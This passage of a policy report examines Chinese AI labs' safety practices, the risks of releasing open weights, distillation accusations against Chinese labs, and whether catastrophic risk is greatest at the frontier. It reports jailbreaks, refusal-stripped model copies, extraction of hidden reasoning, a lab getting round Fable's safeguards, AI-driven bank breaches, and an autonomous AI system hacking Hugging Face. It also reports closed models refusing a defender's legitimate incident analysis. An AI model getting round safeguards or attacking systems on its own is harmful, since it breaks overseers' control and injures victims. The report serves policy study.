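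The assessment follows a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The standard is officially voluntary, but companies follow it in practice because regulators refer to it when judging compliance. Its 2024 predecessor lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. This may be one reason Chinese models refused plainly harmful requests so often in *ELBench*.

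A model could pass this review and still help a skilled user attack a power grid. The review also applies to services in China, so it doesn't protect a company abroad that downloads the weights.

The institute found no binding national rule in China, and no national standard, that explicitly addresses catastrophic risks from frontier models. California's SB 53, by comparison, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A draft standard from Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological and chemical weapons among the abilities that testers might look for, but its testing requirements cover only hacking.

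National guidance goes further than the rules. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in 2025, calls for regular testing and warns about models spreading knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, had followed it with version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The newsletter reported in the same month that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks.

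Chinese institutions don't all give these dangers the same weight. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority in a November 2025 report, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that ten government bodies issued rules in April 2026 requiring companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects. These committees could examine catastrophic risks, but having a committee doesn't prove that a company examines them.

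### Beijing's proposed limits on exporting models

The day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Chinese President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing." He also called for early warning and emergency response systems, and for keeping AI "always under human control." Openness and human control can conflict once a model's weights are public. The Wire China argued that open weights had suited Beijing so far but limits might now be necessary.

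Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of export bans and restrictions. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reported that the restrictions could cover models with 2 trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are above that size. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data.

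The draft has wide exceptions. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it exempts technology that is already public and access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3's weights would therefore stay available, but a successor of the same size might need a license. Concordia AI's newsletter summed up the draft as "not the end of open weight." The ministries took comments until November 15.

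The commerce ministry gave safety as one of its reasons, and mentioned AI systems that could write and modify malicious software on their own. A license requirement for the largest models would meaningfully limit irreversible release, the criticism Chinese companies have done least to address. It would do nothing about weak safeguards, because a foreigner could still jailbreak the same model through an app. The size threshold is also crude, since a smaller model can be more dangerous than a larger one. The ministry also wants to keep valuable technology at home, as the US government does. In June the US Commerce Department had asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, a restriction it later lifted.

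### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the best-known comparison of companies' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the results. The table shows the overall grade and score, where 4.0 is an A, and the results for four of the six areas.

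| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | D |
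| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

All three Chinese companies finished well behind the top three, and Z.ai and DeepSeek had slipped since the previous edition. But Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of xAI and Mistral. The institute called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one," and its grades support that, at least below the top three.

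Whether a company publishes in English explains very little of its score on the index. The institute's staff used Chinese documents and gave the reviewers a guide to Chinese law, and one of the seven reviewers runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai returned the institute's questionnaire, while DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. Mistral and xAI, which face no language barrier, did not return it either.

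A fairer objection is that the index rewards companies for publishing, whatever the language. A Chinese company may report to a regulator what an American one posts on its website, and the institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. The grades suggest that this affects the results. Z.ai and Alibaba fail on "risk assessment", which depends on what companies disclose, but on "current harms", which depends heavily on test scores and known incidents, they come just behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind and ahead of Meta.

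Even so, a company that releases its weights worldwide is at fault if it stays silent about safety, because a hospital in Ohio cannot consult what the company filed in Beijing. The institute wrote that the Chinese companies' ratings in the index largely reflect their regulatory environment, so they already get some credit for obeying Chinese law.

### A reply to critics, or domestic policy

China's compulsory review dates from 2023, Zhipu signed in Seoul in May 2024, and the industry pledge came out in December 2024, a month before R1 made DeepSeek a target. These dates count against reading the Chinese pledges as a public relations response to Western accusations of recklessness. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents collected in April 2024 and found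 at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025) describes a system that already had national guidance, regulations, ethics rules, voluntary standards and local measures.

Foreign opinion did influence the form of some of this. The alliance's pledge closely resembles the Seoul one. In February 2025, China launched a network of institutions it described as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study. That looks more like an attempt to gain a place in international talks than a response to complaints about a particular company.

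The export proposal is harder to classify. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry described the changes as routine and not directed at any country. But AsiaOne reported that the hacking abilities of models like Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing, so Chinese officials may fear the same thing as American ones. Overall, the domestic reading fits the evidence better. If it is right, the companies deserve less credit for steps they would have had to take anyway.

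### Evidence that companies kept their promises

By one account, DeepSeek and other signatories gave their own descriptions in July 2025 of how they had carried out the industry pledge. AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was then missing from a second round of commitments, though people dispute whether that round was a new pledge or only the alliance's work plan.

CAICT also runs safety assessments that companies can register for, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers the latest round. An assessment by the organization behind the pledge is better evidence than a company's word, though not fully independent. CAICT has published unfavorable results. In November 2025, almost a year after 17 companies had promised rigorous testing, it reported that most of the coding models it had tested lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for hacking.

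The most encouraging signs are recent. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September 2026 that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and in October that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for offensive hacking. Both moves address dangers that government testers had found that summer in the two companies' earlier models. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems before publishing the weights.

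## Whether releasing weights is reckless in itself

Z.ai could release GLM-5.3 in stages because it still controlled the weights. A developer that has already published its weights can't do this, and some critics think that publishing is therefore reckless however careful the developer was beforehand. Their argument has four premises:

1. A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded.
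2. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor what those people do with the model.
4. Some capabilities are too dangerous to leave in that condition.

They conclude that publishing a model with such capabilities is reckless.

Even defenders of open weights accept the first premise. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed in July by a large group of technology companies, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control." The House committees' low estimate of the cost supports the second. The third premise doesn't hold when people use open models through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse much as OpenAI can. The House Homeland Security Committee also warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, and that those products are far harder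 to trace than Huawei equipment.

These three premises are true of every open-weight model, including one that can only correct spelling. The charge of recklessness depends on the fourth premise, which applies only to some models.

### Marginal risk

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard way to test the fourth premise, which is to estimate marginal risk. This is the harm an open model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, the web and existing tools. It equals the harm expected if the developer publishes the weights minus the harm expected if it keeps them private. The second figure is never zero, because attackers still have their other tools. A model that recites a recipe from a chemistry textbook, for example, adds very little risk.

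When models mostly supplied information, the natural comparison was with a search engine, as in Amodei's remark about bioweapons and Google.

The comparison with search engines is less useful for the models of 2026, which can carry out work as well as describe it. According to the House committees, an American frontier developer reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release. The report comes from a competitor, but the committees add that NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, identified Z.ai's model as the open-weight model most capable of hacking so far. If developers have withheld every other model that can build such exploits, an open release gives criminals something they could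 not otherwise get.

But attackers also have more alternatives than they did in 2024, including capable closed models that are easy to jailbreak, as Timm and colleagues found with Grok 4.5. Someone who can get dangerous help from a closed model gains less from downloading an open one. A fair estimate of marginal risk therefore compares an open model with the closed model of similar ability that has the weakest safeguards, which may not be Claude or GPT.

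Marginal risk can also be misleading when several companies release models in turn. The first open model with a dangerous ability adds a lot of risk, and the second adds much less because the first is already available. Each developer can then excuse a slightly stronger release by pointing to the last one. These increases may each look small but add up to a large one, and a regulator that judged each release only against the one before it would miss most of it.

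### The letter of July 24

The letter appeared eight days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, while American officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* and credited Microsoft with organizing them. They include Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Mistral and Hugging Face. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* that Google and OpenAI abstained at first, then signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to defend its business.

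Much of the letter is about price, competition and customers' control over their data. Its main safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. It also says that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The signatories also argue that more people can examine an open model, find its flaws and help fix them, as with open-source software. The argument works well for flaws that hurt the user, such as weak resistance to hijacking. But someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep using the old version because it still provides that help.

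### Amodei's reply

In a statement Anthropic published on July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses." He accepted the first three premises for open models from any country, but he thought those premises showed only that open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones.

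Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, and thought the opposite at least as likely. For example, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop Covid-19 vaccines.

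Amodei presented this as a worry and gave no test results for it, but vaccines do take longer to deploy than software fixes. When a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can use the same model to fix it and send the repair to users within days. A vaccine would still need trials, factories and people willing to take it, even if defenders had the same model as the attacker.

He proposed mandatory testing before release instead of a ban. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment, and would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He wanted the question of whether open models pose more risk to be settled by tests "rather than be decided in advance." That is fair to open developers, but tests can settle only part of the question because they only show what a model can do. Whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it also depends on how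 quickly hospitals and banks repair their systems, which testing the model can't show.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* supports similar testing and would make it a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States. If later tests found a flaw, regulators could withdraw the model from the market. This would work well for a closed model, but withdrawing an open one would only stop law-abiding American companies from using it, and every downloaded copy would still work, including those abroad. Testing therefore has to come before publication, wherever the developer is. Amodei acknowledged that testing would need to be global and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation might be possible, since biological weapons threaten China too.

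### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

The best evidence for the letter's argument about defenders came from an incident that same month. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system, which turned out to be running on OpenAI models, had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. To work out what had happened, the company's security team had to analyze large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code.

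The team first sent this material to closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face's explanation that the models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The company did not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis. The Stack quoted the company as saying that this also kept attacker data from leaving its systems.

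This is a real benefit of open weights, and it came partly from a trait that critics condemn. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was willing to develop exploits, which could make the model useful both to an attacker and to the company investigating the attack.

The closed developers could fix some of this without publishing anything, by checking the identity of security teams in advance and giving them versions that block less. But a company under attack might still not want to send stolen passwords to an outside service, and a defender without an existing arrangement might wait days for approval. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an incident, according to SC Media. A company can follow that advice only if somebody has published the weights of a capable model.

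Sacks went further, saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He added that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. But the Hugging Face case involved a defender reading the traces of an attack, and it doesn't follow that models should also help people carry out attacks.

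### The South Korean bank breaches

The House committees' "early warning" was a series of break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions, starting in late September 2026. The committees cited public reports that the attacker had used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

South Korean reporting supports the first half of this. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reported that investigators had found traces of ARTEX, a tool that a Chinese engineer made for companies to test their own security. *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (정, 2026) described a Chinese-language ARTEX label on some of the servers used in the attacks. It also explained that ARTEX can call on Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and others but is not itself an AI model.

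The American security firm CrowdStrike reported on October 7, in *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Lee (2026) repeated this finding in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* and attributed it to CrowdStrike rather than to the police. The attacker also used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Police were still unsure whether they were looking for one person or a group. By October 9 they had enlarged the investigating team from 28 to 43 people, according to 서 (2026) in *경찰, 금융권 해킹 수사팀 43명으로 확대…국제공조 수사 본격화*.

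Claude's part is less clear than some headlines suggested. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report, cited CrowdStrike as saying that the attacker asked Claude where criminals sell stolen Korean data. But some Claude Code sessions ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, so a request typed into Claude Code may not have gone to a Claude model.

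How the attacker reached DeepSeek matters more to the argument about open weights. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the attacker "likely" went through a reseller of access to AI models. If the reseller passed requests to DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek could have screened them, and the failure was in safeguards and monitoring. Open weights would matter only if the reseller ran its own copy of the model. Either way, nobody has shown that the attacker downloaded a model and removed its refusals, as one would expect if the argument against open release were right.

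The harm was serious but limited. Shinhan Bank reported that about 25,000 customers were affected, and Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, put the total at 68,000 or more people across at least seven institutions. 최 (2026), in *AI가 은행을 뚫었다?*, reported that the authorities found no sign of leaked passwords or one-time codes. In that account, AI greatly shortened the work of finding weak services and querying them repeatedly, but it created no new weaknesses, and some of those services, such as loan lookups, may not have checked properly who could see which customer's data. The marginal risk here was in speed and scale. A CrowdStrike executive told reporters that AI allows "one human to target many customers in a very short period of time."

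The breaches are better evidence about whether a release can be undone, though they involved ARTEX, an AI agent, rather than a model. Its developer stopped public releases and support on October 8 because of the misuse (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026). By then, 김 and 최 had reported that hundreds of servers worldwide were running it (*금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)*, 2026). 유 warned that nobody could recall the copies already in circulation (*'금융권 해킹 사용' 아르텍스 개발자 "프로그램 업데이트 중단"*, 2026).

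Nine days later, CrowdStrike saw a different attacker begin using it. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), the firm links this group to China and says it targeted more than 200 organizations and broke deep into the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and "another commercial LLM" as the models involved. The developer had responded responsibly on learning of the misuse, but too late to make a difference. CrowdStrike is among the companies that signed the July letter.

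### Making open release safer

Refusals are a poor safeguard for an open model because the dangerous ability remains in the weights. A better approach is to publish a model that lacks the ability, which developers can try to do by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Amodei also pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies," which he thought might make open models safer. If a developer could confine a dangerous ability to one part of a model and leave that part out of the published file, a jailbreak could not unlock it. A determined user might still teach the model the ability, but would need the right data and expertise.

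This approach seems more promising for biology than for hacking. A model can write good software without knowing how to make a virus more contagious, but it can't be very good at repairing security flaws without being able to find them. A model that couldn't find them would have been much less useful to Hugging Face.

Delay may do more good against hacking. A developer can give security teams a new model weeks or months before publishing the weights, so they can use it to find and repair flaws first. Testers should also examine a version with the refusals trained out, since a capable attacker will use that version.

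### The level at which the argument succeeds

Releasing weights is not reckless in itself. For a model like R1 or gpt-oss, the fourth premise is false or at least unproven, and the benefits to users are clear. The argument that release is reckless succeeds once a model with its refusals removed would give an attacker serious help that is not available elsewhere, and defenders could not use the same model to catch up in time.

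In biology, a model reaches that level when it could guide people without specialist training through making a pandemic virus. Openly releasing such a model would be reckless even after a long delay, because a few months' warning would not be enough time to produce and distribute a vaccine. There is no public evidence that an open model has reached this level, but DeepSeek's and Alibaba's silence about biological risk is not evidence that their models fall below it. A company can be reckless by failing to check, even if its model later turns out to be harmless.

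In hacking, the level keeps rising because defenders improve as they get better models. The bank breaches fell below it because they relied on weaknesses that a patient person could have found. A model that matches Mythos Preview is the first open model that can reasonably be said to have reached it. How reckless its release was depends largely on how long defenders had comparable models before anyone could download it.

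## The charge that Chinese labs copy American models

American companies and officials say that Chinese labs caught up so quickly partly by training their models on answers from Claude and GPT. They usually complain both that the labs took something valuable without permission and that the copied models gained American abilities without American safeguards. But copying alone doesn't prove that a lab is reckless, because it could get the answers dishonestly and still build a safe model.

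### How distillation works

In distillation, one model (the teacher) produces examples that another (the student) learns from. A developer collects prompts, often about a million, covering the skills it wants the student to learn, sends them to the teacher, and throws out the bad answers. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers piece by piece, much as the student earlier learned to predict ordinary text. Developers call this stage supervised fine-tuning. It adjusts the student's weights until the student answers similarly to the teacher, even on questions the teacher never received.

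The developer gets only samples of the teacher model's behavior, not its weights, and the student model learns whatever is common in those samples. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert offers this as the reason some Chinese models' responses identify them as Claude.

Samples of reasoning are especially valuable for training a student model because they show the steps that lead to an answer. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but closed labs often hide this text or show customers only a summary. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on exact reasoning did better at coding and defensive security than those trained on summaries.

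After that, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and put the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Labs now do much more of this, so Lambert thinks distillation contributes less to the finished model than it once did. He also thinks that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that distillation helps most when a lab moves into a field where it is far behind.

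Even the accusers accept some distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem," as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But Anthropic's terms bar customers from using Claude to develop competing models, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic also does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs reach it through resellers who run networks of fake accounts.

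### The accusations

OpenAI made the accusation first, in January 2025, when it said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In a memo to a House committee on February 12, 2026, it again accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, TechInformed reported.

Eleven days later, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to the Chinese company MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the labs from IP addresses, request metadata and, in Moonshot's case, a match with the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

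The US government took up the charge in April, when Kratsios accused mostly China-based actors of copying American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese Embassy called this "pure slander," PC Gamer reported. In July, within a week of Kimi K3's release, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had used Fable as a teacher in developing K3, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*.

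On September 8, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, Defense One reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) appeared two days later and is the most detailed accusation so far. It covers seven Chinese labs and gives counts for five. The counts are for different periods, so they can't be used to rank the labs.

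| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Harvested Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed Kimi customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the exchanges for training |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected customers' requests |
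| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Used Claude to clean up harvested reasoning |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

If Anthropic is right about Moonshot and DeepSeek, both companies treated their customers recklessly, whatever one thinks of distillation. They sent an American company the data of people who believed they were using Kimi or DeepSeek. One of these users, whom Anthropic thought likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analyzing surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek also passed along working passwords for a Russian government database. This would count against the view that these labs simply obey the Chinese state, since few states would want a company in San Francisco to have such material.

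Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published on October 12, 2026, is mostly about countermeasures. The company estimated that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%.

### Moonshot's denial and the missing weeks

Just Security reported that Moonshot denied distilling Kimi K3 from other models and credited its own innovations. According to the blogger ignacyr, the company also said that the 37 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were too short a time to train such a model. Lambert, who has no stake in Moonshot's defense and believes Chinese labs distill, agreed that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for Kimi K3.

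Anthropic's September report doesn't support Kratsios's claim about Fable. It describes Moonshot sending the vast majority of one large batch of relayed requests to Opus, an older and cheaper line of Claude models. The only lab it describes targeting Fable is Z.ai. So the public evidence for Kratsios's claim is poor, but there is much better evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude in some form, and the argument from release dates doesn't rebut that evidence.

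China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27, in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The ministry gave no examples. Even if the claim is true, training on an openly published model within its license is not comparable to opening thousands of accounts under false names.

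A better objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the logs. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report sympathetic to the accusers, warns that the counts from Anthropic's earlier disclosures are "provider-reported allegations." It adds that benchmarks can't show how much of Chinese models' gains came from copying and how much from Chinese engineering.

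Lambert had dismissed the samples Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and others as very small. The later figure for DeepSeek, 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks, makes that view harder to defend, though many of those exchanges may have been ordinary customer requests that never became training data. Several Chinese labs seem very likely to have copied from Claude on a large scale, but the claim that copying is the core of their strategy goes well beyond the public evidence.

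### Whether it is theft

While officials threatened sanctions, Just Security argued that national security powers were the wrong tool for defending a company's intellectual property. It recommended that the accusing company go to the US International Trade Commission, an agency that works much like a court and can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. A hearing there would require the company to produce its logs and let Moonshot contest them.

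Anthropic would first have to say which right Moonshot had infringed. Breaking terms of service is a breach of contract. American law generally gives no copyright in text that a machine wrote by itself, so Anthropic would have difficulty claiming ownership of Claude's answers. Hidden reasoning might qualify as a trade secret. But OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar case in which the operators manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, without breaking encryption or entering a database. The venue is also a problem. In 2015, in a case about digital models of teeth, a federal appeals court held that the International Trade Commission's power over imports covers physical goods and not electronic data. Under that ruling, the commission probably couldn't stop anyone from downloading Kimi K3.

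The accusers have faced similar charges. Authors and news publishers have sued OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for training on their work without permission. OpenAI also asked the White House for the freedom to train on copyrighted material.

The closest parallel is a case against Anthropic. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, which copyright law permits without the owner's consent. But he held that this did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. On that reasoning, learning from someone else's work can be lawful even if the work was obtained unlawfully. Anthropic can't easily defend its own training and also call it theft whenever a model learns from Claude's answers, so its complaint has to rest on how the labs got those answers.

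On that point the Chinese labs look worse than a company that only scrapes public web pages. Anthropic says the reseller networks the labs used relied on false identities, stolen credit cards and stolen access keys. The labs also used the answers to build a direct substitute for the product that generated them, which courts may treat more harshly. In February 2025 a judge ruled against Ross Intelligence, an American startup that had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to train a competing research tool. Ross appealed. But the authors have the stronger claim in one respect, because they own copyrights in their books.

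The charge of hypocrisy therefore seriously weakens the property complaint. It does not affect the safety complaint, because pirating a novel removes no safeguards.

### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards." Some safeguards are necessarily lost, because the filters and account checks around Claude are separate from its answers, and a student model trained on those answers can't learn them. A student could learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a lab harvesting code and data analysis collects almost only helpful answers, and training on those pushes the student toward answering. This would explain why, in the aiXamine experiment, learning from another model's answers almost wiped out a student's resistance to attack.

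However, a lab can restore refusals with its own safety training, and Alibaba is the best example. Anthropic accuses it of the largest copying campaign and says the harvested reasoning went into Qwen 3.5. Yet the Qwen 3.5 model in the aiXamine tests resisted jailbreaks about as well as Claude, so it had safeguards, though uneven ones. A lab that built an equally capable model without copying would also have to add safeguards. The main danger is that copying is faster, so a lab may get a dangerous ability before it has added them.

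That danger depends on whether copying a model transfers its dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 did surprisingly badly when government testers asked it to exploit flaws in Chrome, Google's web browser. It scored 32.2%, against 76.2% for the leading American models, which gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks while Kimi K3 never did. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this is because Claude's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a lab that trained on Claude's answers would have few examples to learn from. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking. Either way, Kimi K3 lacked effective safeguards against hacking but had not acquired the best American models' skill at it.

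Anthropic, however, reports research finding that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gave no figures, but the idea is plausible and is consistent with OpenAI's experiment with reasoning.

Anthropic's account of Z.ai is more worrying than either result. According to Anthropic, Z.ai set out to copy hacking skill specifically before releasing GLM-5.3. It built puzzles from public lists of software flaws and tried to use Fable as the teacher, but the attempt failed because of Fable's safeguards. Its employees then used another American lab's top model to solve the puzzles, and Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the solutions, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. If this account is right, Z.ai deliberately went after a dangerous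 skill, which is much closer to recklessness than collecting answers about spreadsheets. It would also mean that dangerous skills can pass from a closed lab with weak safeguards to an open model.

The American labs are now closing some of these gaps. In an OpenAI test, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 54% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. O’Shei objects that hiding the reasoning from copiers also hides it from customers, who pay for it and need it to supervise the model, since it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions.

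## Whether catastrophic risk is greatest at the frontier or among followers

Chinese labs still trail the leading American labs on most tests, regardless of how they make their progress. Critics who consider them the greater danger therefore have to explain why labs that are behind should worry people more.

### The two arguments

People who worry most about the frontier argue that the strongest models gain a new dangerous ability first, and that their developers may not know about it until training is over. Employees can then use the model before its release, so it could cause harm before any outsider has tested it. A lab that reaches the same ability half a year later can learn from what went wrong the first time. To escape human control, a model would also have to outwit the people overseeing it, and the most capable models are closest to being able to do that.

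The view that catastrophic risk is greatest at the frontier leads to limits on the leading labs, whatever country they are in. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous AI advances but keep current, safe applications available. On that reasoning, a lab that reproduces the best model from several months ago adds little to the main danger.

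People who worry most about followers focus on how many people can use a dangerous ability. While only one company has a model that can build serious cyberattacks, it can choose its customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Once several companies have such a model, at least one of them is likely to guard it poorly or publish the weights. Followers usually have less money and computing power, so careful testing takes a larger share of their resources, and a delay can use up the few months in which their model is competitive.

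The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, explains why this spread is hard to prevent. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing a given level of performance falls quickly once somebody has reached it. She writes that an ability that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching a few very large projects, but to keep a given ability away from criminals it has to watch more people every year.

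In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reports that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, jyn (2026) estimated that a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, would run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. Somebody had already published a copy of that model with the refusals removed. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals running such a model privately could manage teams of hacking agents through every stage of a break-in.

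### Misuse, accident and loss of control

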